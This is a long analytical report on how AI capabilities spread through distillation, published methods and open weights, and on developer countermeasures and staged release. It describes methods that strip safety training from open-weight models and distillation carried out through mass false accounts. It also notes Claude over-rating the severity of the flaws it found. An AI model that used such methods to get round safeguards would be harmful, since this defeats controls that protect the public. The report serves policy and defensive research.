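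DeepSeek published R1 about four months later, with its weights and a paper describing the method. The simplest version, R1-Zero, was trained on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Its score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

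Other people could then follow the paper. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues had reproduced the basic effect in a small model for less than $30 of computing. Their model, TinyZero, learned to check and revise its own attempts at a number puzzle. It was far less capable than R1, but they did not need R1's answers to train it.

R1 is a less clear case because OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included text written by other companies' models. TinyZero is therefore better evidence than R1 that a published method can be enough to reproduce an effect. R1 is more useful for judging how far a well-funded laboratory can get once it knows that something is possible.

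A published method is not always enough to reproduce a capability. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild biological AI tools, sometimes from a paper's abstract and sometimes from the whole paper. K3 scored zero for designability in all three of its attempts from an abstract and all three from a whole paper. Designability roughly measures whether a proposed protein structure could be made.

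### Comparison with reverse engineering

Someone who reverse-engineers a rifle can measure every part, but still has to work out how the factory hardened the steel and in what order it made the cuts.

A company that distils a hosted model has no access to its weights, so it trains its own model on the hosted model's answers to its questions. This training replaces the work an engineer would have to do to take a product apart and learn how to copy it. DeepSeek, for example, did not have to find out which of R1's weights were responsible for algebra before a smaller model could learn algebra from R1.

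The distiller also depends on the owner for longer. Once a factory has bought a rifle, the manufacturer cannot stop it from studying that rifle. A hosted model's owner can stop answering at any time, which is why a distiller needs so many accounts. (An open-weight model can be a teacher too, and then its developer can't cut anyone off.)

Learning from a published method is closer to what the Soviet Union did with Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb. The recipient gets an explanation instead of a specimen, and still has to repeat much of the work. Proof that something is possible gives a laboratory less information, but removes the risk of working for years on an idea that can't succeed. In AI, repeating the work can be very cheap. TinyZero took only rented chips and a few days. Repeating it at the scale of o1 or K3 is expensive, and few laboratories have enough computing power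 to use what they have read.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. The false names and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes could therefore cause a distiller more legal trouble than the training itself. Anthropic's terms of service also forbid training a competing model on Claude's answers, but it would be difficult to enforce them against a company in Beijing that signed up under 5,380 false identities.

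### What a developer can do after the copying

Closing accounts stops some of the collection. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation and ban them together, and it can require users to prove their identity. It has also made Claude's answers less useful for training a student model by having Claude summarise its reasoning, though this also prevents honest customers from reading the full reasoning.

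These measures seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carried the November Reuters report, says that Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, partly because distillation had become harder. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. The company says the smaller model's new design lets it match models three or four times as large, so a developer that loses access to the model it copies may still find other ways to improve its own.

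A developer can also ask its government for help. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes China's large and growing shortage of computing power, which makes distillation attractive and gives the United States something to restrict. Moonshot rents computers abroad to train its models. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more if the November chip rule cut off its access to those computers completely.

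Sanctions on particular companies are another possibility. In November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List, citing the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Moonshot was not among them, and the department did not cite distillation.

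Otherwise the developer can keep improving its own models. When a better Claude comes out, a developer that trained its model on last spring's Claude has to find a new way to access Claude, or a different model to train on, to keep up. As with K3's successors, this matters more to a business that wants to stay ahead of its rivals than to anyone worried about a dangerous ability.

The developer cannot delete the saved answers. Resellers have already sold some of them, and SenseTime bought transcripts that other people's applications had recorded. The developer also cannot remove what a student model has learned from the answers. A court could order a company to destroy a model, as the FTC did with Everalbum, but an American court would struggle to enforce such an order in China. If Claude's answers did help to train K3, an order against Moonshot would also not remove the copies that people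 have downloaded since July.

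## Limits built into weights before release

Nobody can recall the copies of a model that people have downloaded, so any limit on those copies has to be built into the file. Someone who runs the weights on their own computer can avoid the usual safeguards by leaving out the host's filters and undoing the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

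Researchers have also tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the weights to resist modification, encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved hardware, and marking them so that investigators can trace copies.

### Leaving material out of the training data

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning instead of restoring an existing ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with different data filters. The filters were meant to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers measured this knowledge with a public test of related but fairly harmless biology.

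The filter used a list of key terms, which another AI model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and deleted only about 5 per cent of that stage. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

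The researchers also had to revise the multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities in other subjects.

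The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. That is still only about 0.06 per cent of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one run of this further training would cost about $50 in rented computing.

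O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is little training in absolute terms. They think finding suitable text would be harder for an attacker than the training itself, and note that the biology documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. This is a fair point about the first attacker, but later ones may not need the text, because the first can publish the retrained model.

The filtered models could also use the missing information if someone supplied it. They did well on 1,000 questions the researchers wrote when each prompt included a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made them fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues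 point out that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That seems less reassuring for a more capable model, which could explain the paper and combine it with others.

The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the training text, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false material often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the material made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

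### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which kept more of the useful surrounding text.

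Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents produced a gap of about thirtyfold. Both gaps grew with model size. The largest model also needed about 13 times as much retraining as one treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after training.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences and help biologists predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and their main safeguard has been to filter the training data. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, for example, left out large amounts of viral data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their own models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering damaged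 predictions about viral proteins more in the larger models, and it hardly affected predictions about other proteins.

Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, reaching $47 to $79 for the largest model. Someone who already has the right data could therefore undo this safeguard cheaply, at least at the sizes tested so far.

How well filtering works depends on the subject as well as the size. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as producing abusive language. They cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since the two require much of the same knowledge.

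### Keeping one part at home

Filtering also denies the ability to the developer, which may have customers with good uses for it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the ability into a part of the model that the developer can remove.

The GRAM method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, text on that subject always adjusts its module but only sometimes adjusts the rest of the model. Most of what the model learns about virology, for example, should then end up in the virology module. The developer could remove that module before publishing the weights and keep a complete version on its own servers for approved customers.

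Roland and colleagues tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). Removing modules left a model much like one trained on filtered data. One training run could also replace the five that filtering would need to produce a separate model for each group of customers. The approach matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

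Publishing a model but keeping its virology module on the developer's servers is the closest AI counterpart to Russia's arrangement with the Shenyang factory, which received fighter kits while the engines still came from Russia. A customer who needs the module has to keep using those servers, and the developer can end that access, but it cannot recall the published part.

GRAM has been through much lighter tests than the *Deep Ignorance* models. Roland and colleagues retrained theirs on only about half a million tokens, and expect that an attacker with more data or computing could recover some of the ability. In practice, developers also cannot label every document correctly. When half the training text had no labels, the model without its modules still predicted the sensitive text as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85 per cent,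 so GRAM coped better, but 60 per cent is hardly ignorance. (Some of that is probably general skill with language, which helps a small model predict text on any subject.)

### Training weights to resist modification

Developers can also leave the training data alone and try to make the finished model hard to change. For instance, they might simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights until the safeguards survive them.

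Attempts to build limits into weights before release have mostly failed so far. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to their *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* gives a similar figure for current methods of tamper-resistant training, which people can undo within minutes. This is likely because late-stage training tends to hide an ability without removing it.

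Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings for each. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against attack. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing help, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general test. Under the most damaging attack that counted, every model, including the five hardened ones, scored above 0.74.

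They also cite a review which found that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outsiders usually need no more than several hundred to break even the best defences. This is a good reason to be careful with any new defence that only its inventors have tested.

One such defence came out in November 2026. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with suppression while the model is still learning. They used medicine as the stand-in again and first removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they then took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form:

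ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

Here θ is the model's weights, L is its error in predicting the text, and ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. The step size is η, and c multiplies the size of the suppression steps by five for most of the models and by three for the biggest. An ordinary step makes the model slightly better at predicting the kept text, and a suppression step makes it worse at predicting medical text.

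Glarou and Jaggi then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models of about 1 billion parameters:

| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
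| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the defence about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering documents alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, it was only three times as hard to undo, so the benefit seems to grow with model size, which is encouraging. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly twenty books' worth of text, and about 0.01 per cent of what the model trained on. That figure is much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the models and tests were different, so we can't tell from the two figures which defence is stronger.

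*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to interfere with the learning process itself. Training changes a weight according to its gradient, which indicates how the change would affect the model's error. The method finds parts of the network that a forbidden ability would probably use and pushes them into a range where the gradient is close to zero, so later training has little effect through them. The protection covers only those parts, and an attacker's training may still work through the rest of the network.

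### Encrypted weights and approved hardware

A developer can also put the model on a customer's machines without letting the customer read the weights. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, has published a design for this.

The developer encrypts the weights before sending them, so a copy of the file is useless without the key. When the customer starts the model, the machine sets up an enclave, a protected area that its operating system and administrators cannot look into. In a step called attestation, the hardware then produces a signed report of the loaded software, and the signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip. A key service checks the report and sends the decryption key into the enclave only if everything matches.

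The key service can also check the customer's licence, which makes revocation possible. If the developer ends the licence, the service refuses the next request for a key. A machine that already has the key could keep running the model until it restarts, so a developer that wants a quick shutdown has to make the machine request the key again at regular intervals.

Companies already sell systems of this kind. In 2025 Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on NVIDIA's protected hardware, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page also lists the speech company Deepgram, as well as Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect model weights on business customers' premises. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the protection slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7 per cent and one with 70 billion by almost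 nothing.

Refusing a key doesn't work for the Google customers whose data centres have no outside network connection. The developer would need to give them a key that expires by itself, or have someone on the site.

Accounts of how well the hardware protects the weights differ slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected the whole time they are in the chip's memory, while *CloakLM* (2026) explains that they are stored there unencrypted, behind controls that stop unauthorised software from reading them. Both can be right, but controls that block software are less reassuring when the customer has the machine in its own building. The developer also has to trust the chipmaker. Computing directly on encrypted weights would remove most of the need for that trust, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*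 (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes current methods as too inefficient for large language models.

Other designs differ in how much they require from the hardware. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes an encrypted file format that needs only ordinary software to open. The encryption protects the weights if the file is stolen, but an authorised user's computer still has to decrypt them to run the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) proposes weights that work properly only with a secret key, but leaves large language models and key revocation to future work. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) would tie each licence to a single device, so a customer could not move the weights to another.

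In the most extreme case, a manufacturer could build the weights permanently into a chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) discusses this option. It would make the model very hard to copy, but not easier to revoke. Unless the chip also required a licence check, its owner could use it for as long as it worked, much as an air force can keep flying an aircraft after falling out with the country that sold it.

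These arrangements differ from open release. The customer can keep its data on its own premises, but it cannot study the weights, change them freely, give them to somebody else or count on having them next year. In practice, it has a hosted model that runs in its own building. Encryption does not help with weights that are already public, and a single leaked unencrypted copy could spread as Miqu did.

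### Marking weights

A developer that publishes its weights may at least want to recognise them later. It can add a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights or in the text the model produces. Investigators can also look for a fingerprint, which is a set of features that identifies a model and its descendants. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes both as ways to detect unauthorised use.

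Marks could help with some of the problems that make takedowns difficult. A good fingerprint might still match a compressed copy whose hash has changed. It could also have shown users of Composer 2 that it was a version of Kimi K2.5. A developer that gives each early customer a differently marked copy might work out who leaked one.

*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) notes that a watermark in a model's output doesn't stop the model from running, and that further training can often weaken or remove the watermark. The paper favors digital signatures, which let a computer check that a file is genuine before running it. Signatures help a company avoid a tampered model, but someone who wants the tampered version can skip the check.

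The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which police find useful even though a careful person can avoid leaving prints. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt the techniques. If Hugging Face checked every upload for known marks, it could find many renamed copies, though not those people share privately.

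Enforcement also requires that someone has broken a rule. Proving that a model descends from gpt-oss would not help OpenAI remove it, because the Apache licence allows modified copies. Moonshot could do more with such proof against a large host selling access to K3 without an agreement.

### Sealed parts and missing parts

A licensor that wants to protect its technology can leave out the hardest part, or ship it sealed so that the licensee can use it without learning how to make it. Developers are trying similar methods with weights, but only some of these let them change their minds after release.

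| Approach | Counterpart in licensed production | Does it limit what people receive? | Can the developer revoke it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out training data | Withholding some of the drawings | Yes, until someone retrains the model | No |
| Keeping a module on its servers | Supplying kits but making the engine at home | Yes, until someone retrains the model | Access to the module only |
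| Resisting modification | A sealed part that the licensee can open | Not reliably | No |
| Encrypting the weights | A sealed part that needs the licensor's permission to start | Yes, while the protection holds | Yes, while it controls the keys |
| Marking the weights | A serial number | No | No |

Withholding a part works less well for model weights than it did for fighter aircraft. China needed another Russian engine for every new aircraft, but one person can train the missing knowledge back into a model and share the result with everyone.

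The developer also has to decide what to leave out before it trains the model, when it may not yet know which abilities will prove dangerous. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

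## What staged release keeps reversible

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after training can still act on the discovery, as long as it has not published the weights. Staged release gives the developer time to do so. It lets a few people use the model first, watches what happens, and then decides whether to give more or fewer people access.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes its models' weights, sets out a path of this kind in its 2026 framework, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. At each step the company would choose the most open option the evidence supports, and it doesn't assume that every model will reach the end of the path.

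### From internal use to open weights

The first stage is internal use, in which the developer's staff use the model for their own work and test it for dangerous abilities. The company can stop at any time without taking anything away from a customer. But a few hundred or a few thousand employees with similar jobs will not try everything that the public would.

Next, the developer can offer access to vetted partners, such as security companies and universities. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off any individual partner, though the partner keeps what it has learned. Partners try the model on real systems that the developer could not easily imitate in a test. But the developer learns little from them about deliberate misuse, because it chose people it trusted.

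Monitored public access gives the developer some evidence about misuse, because it can see what strangers want from the model and which safeguards they try to get around. The developer still has all the host's controls, up to a complete withdrawal like Anthropic's in June 2026, but it has no control over answers that users have saved.

In hosted fine-tuning, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker service, customers train their own version of the model on the provider's servers. The customer chooses the data, the training steps and the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can monitor what customers do and end their access. It also learns what the model can do once adapted. This is riskier than only letting people send requests, because a customer may train away the model's refusals.

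White-box access lets researchers examine a model's weights and internal activity. Researchers working with open weights found that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in that activity, which makes them easy to remove. Whether the developer can revoke white-box access depends on where the weights are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes two arrangements. In a sandbox, researchers experiment with the model without holding the weights, so the developer can shut them out. In a verified-access programme, researchers apply for access, much as they do for medical data from collections such as UK Biobank, and those approved download the weights under security rules. The developer then knows who has the weights but has, at best, a promise to delete them. Mistral was in a similar position before a customer's employee leaked Miqu.

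Once the weights are open, the developer can no longer revoke access to the model. It gets its best evidence at this stage, because anyone can test the model however they like, but it can use that evidence only for decisions about its next model.

Hosted fine-tuning seems to offer the best tradeoff of these stages. People can change the model much as they could after an open release, and the developer can still stop them. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to recommend it, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's recommendation.

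Thinking Machines has yet to say what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or what should make a developer pause. This is a large gap in the framework, and the company acknowledges it. Without such rules, a developer can end up advancing a release by schedule instead of by evidence.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

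These stages differed from the ones above because OpenAI published weights every time. It could not take back any version it had released and could only withhold the larger ones it had not yet released.

Between releases, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no evidence that they had done so, and those people seemed to have little technical skill. It also shared the larger versions early with outside researchers. Cornell University researchers found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which it considered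 too low to rely on alone.

Meanwhile, others were building their own versions. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. His copy was later found to be weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replication that had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model 11 weeks later.

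OpenAI controlled the final stage of GPT-2's release for about six months at most. It used the time to learn how convincing the model's text was and how well a detector worked, which helped people who had to deal with machine-written text. But nothing it found led it to stop, so the GPT-2 release doesn't show whether a developer would withhold a model after a bad result.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic used an early stage of Claude Mythos Preview's release mainly to give defenders a head start. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to secure their software. Anthropic offered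 up to $100 million in usage credits.

The plan resembles the usual way of reporting software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and the maintainers normally have 90 days to publish a fix, called a patch, before the details become public.

Some patches were ready by the launch. Maintainers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had fixed a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg had fixed a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

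After that, the partners found flaws much faster than people could fix them.

| Software | Flaws found or reported | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, the web browser | 271 found | 271 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws only, by 22 May | 530 reported | 75 |
| Open-source projects, all flaws, by 2 November | 5,087 reported | 629 |
| Glasswing findings, April to July | At least 129,000 found | No public total |

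The first two rows come from Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the third from the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports to open-source projects. The figure of 129,000 verified flaws is Anthropic's own, as reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checks Anthropic's figures against a critic's. It explains that the last row has no total because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, and those fixes never appear on the dashboard.

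Open-source software is slow to fix because volunteers maintain much of it. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and design a patch. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies found it easier to repair their own code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale.

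In June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the dangerous flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected everyone to take its word for the rest (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But it publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the record.

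The harshest count comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It sets 217 fixes against 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". Both numbers make the record look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that no outside firm has reviewed, and the 217 are only the flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic's wider count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. VulnCheck also reports only 15 new fixes between September and November, but the wider count rose by 208 in that period, from the 421 that VulnCheck's own researcher noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

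By November, even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

Many of the flaws were less serious than they first appeared. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings and found one flaw of low severity.

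VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This could mean either that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that the early warning worked.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found OpenAI's model about as capable as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April, 23 days after Project Glasswing began, that GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Its release did not end the head start over people who wanted a model with no safeguards, because OpenAI could still monitor its users and cut them off.

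Those people would need open weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models matched the best hosted models of four and five months earlier on narrow cybersecurity tasks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived in August or September 2026, before most of the reported flaws had patches. AISI warns against assuming that it applies, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Kimi K3, published in late July, was still well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws. But AISI thought defenders had little time, as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

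On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but the public had no way to know what evidence had justified the release.

### When waiting pays

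A simple example shows what staging has to achieve to be worth the trouble. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth 10 to its users. There is a probability of 0.08 that the model will cause serious harm, which would cost 100. If the developer publishes at once, the expected value is:

10 − 0.08 × 100 = 2

Alternatively, the developer can test the model in stages first, which costs 1. If the model is dangerous, the tests catch this with probability d and the developer withholds the weights, which is worth 0. If the tests miss the danger, the developer publishes and the result is 10 − 100, or −90. If the model is safe, it publishes and the users get their 10. The expected value is then:

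0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × (1 − d) × (−90) − 1 = 1 + 7.2d

Staging therefore adds 7.2d − 1 compared with publishing at once, where d is the share of dangers the tests catch. The gain is positive when d is above about 0.14, so even tests that miss most dangers can be worth running. If they catch half, the gain is 2.6.

Withholding the weights gains less if another developer might publish an equivalent model that is just as dangerous. If this happens with probability r, whatever the first developer does, withholding prevents the harm only when the other developer does not publish, and the gain falls to 7.2d(1 − r) − 1.

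| Probability that a rival publishes | Gain if tests catch half of dangers | Lowest d at which staging pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | None |

At 0.9, even perfect tests would not be worth running. OpenAI was in roughly this position by autumn 2019, when anyone could download Gokaslan and Cohen's model.

The formula leaves out what defenders do with the time. Suppose the rival is certain to publish, but only after the stages end, and by then defenders have reduced the harm by a fraction p. Staging then adds 8p − 1, even if the tests catch nothing. It is worthwhile if the preparation prevents more than an eighth of the harm, which is the argument for something like Project Glasswing.

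The example also assumes that the tests never raise a false alarm. If they lead the developer to withhold a safe model with probability f, the gain falls by 9.2f. If the tests catch half of dangers and there is no rival, a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent would cancel the benefit. Withholding a safe model is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one, because a developer that still has the weights can publish them later.

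### Inkling and the rising baseline

For a developer whose model is no better than those already available to download, r is effectively 1. Thinking Machines made this argument when it published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small. It asked whether the models would add "material incremental risk" to that posed by existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines tested both models in three ways. Its own staff measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their ability to use that knowledge, and their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then looked for problems: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply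 with harmful requests, then measured their dangerous abilities again.

In every test the models were comparable to other open-weight models, and removing their refusals did not reveal much more ability. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

The fine-tuning test is the most useful of the three, because refusals don't last long in a published model. But it trained the models to stop refusing, which mostly brings out what they already know. A determined attacker could also teach them new material, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its own models. Since the same is true of other downloadable models, this gap matters less for comparing Inkling with them than it would for claiming that Inkling is safe.

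The comparison is open to objection. OpenAI had used a similar one for gpt-oss in 2025, when it tested fine-tuned versions and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, and the next developer could compare its own model with those.

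If developers apply the test strictly, the baseline cannot rise, because each new model can be no more dangerous than the most dangerous existing one. In practice it can rise because developers allow some margin. If every release could be 5 per cent more dangerous than the last (another invented number), the baseline would double after about 15 releases, even if no single developer seemed reckless. A developer may also compare its open model with hosted ones, as OpenAI did, even though their hosts can still switch them off. Some developers don't apply the test at all, so the least cautious one can set the baseline for everyone else.

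A new model can also increase risk without being more capable than the most dangerous existing one. If it matches that model but runs on a laptop, many more people can use the same ability. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use and decided that it would not.

The test is a sensible way to judge whether one release changes anything. Withholding Inkling would have deprived its users of some benefit and done little to stop an attacker, who could have downloaded another model. But the test doesn't require anyone to decide how dangerous the best open-weight model should be allowed to become. AISI describes the growing cyber skills of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Limiting that risk would require a fixed threshold, which Özcan and colleagues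 want government AI safety institutes to help define. However, a threshold would bind only the developers who accepted it. If one developer ignored it, the others would again argue that their own releases added no risk.

### What delay costs

The example above subtracted 1 for testing but nothing for the delay, and models lose value quickly. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 in a little over three months. If the model in the example delivered its benefit of 10 evenly over three months, a one-month delay would lose a third of it, and staging would be worthwhile only if the tests caught about 58 per cent of dangers, rather than 14 per cent. This slightly exaggerates the loss, because people keep using old models.

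Users for whom a hosted version is unsuitable, such as hospitals, lose the most. Özcan and colleagues also expect open weights to help the wider economy, but they concede that few studies have examined this, and they rely on estimates for open-source software.

Researchers lose time too. Much of what they know about how easily refusals can be removed comes from examining and modifying the internals of open models. Vetted white-box access can replace some of this work, but someone has to pay for the machines and review the applications, and an unknown student with a good idea may not be approved.

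Restricted access both helps and hinders defenders. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Those outside the project also depended on members to tell them about flaws. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, Quartz (2026) reported.

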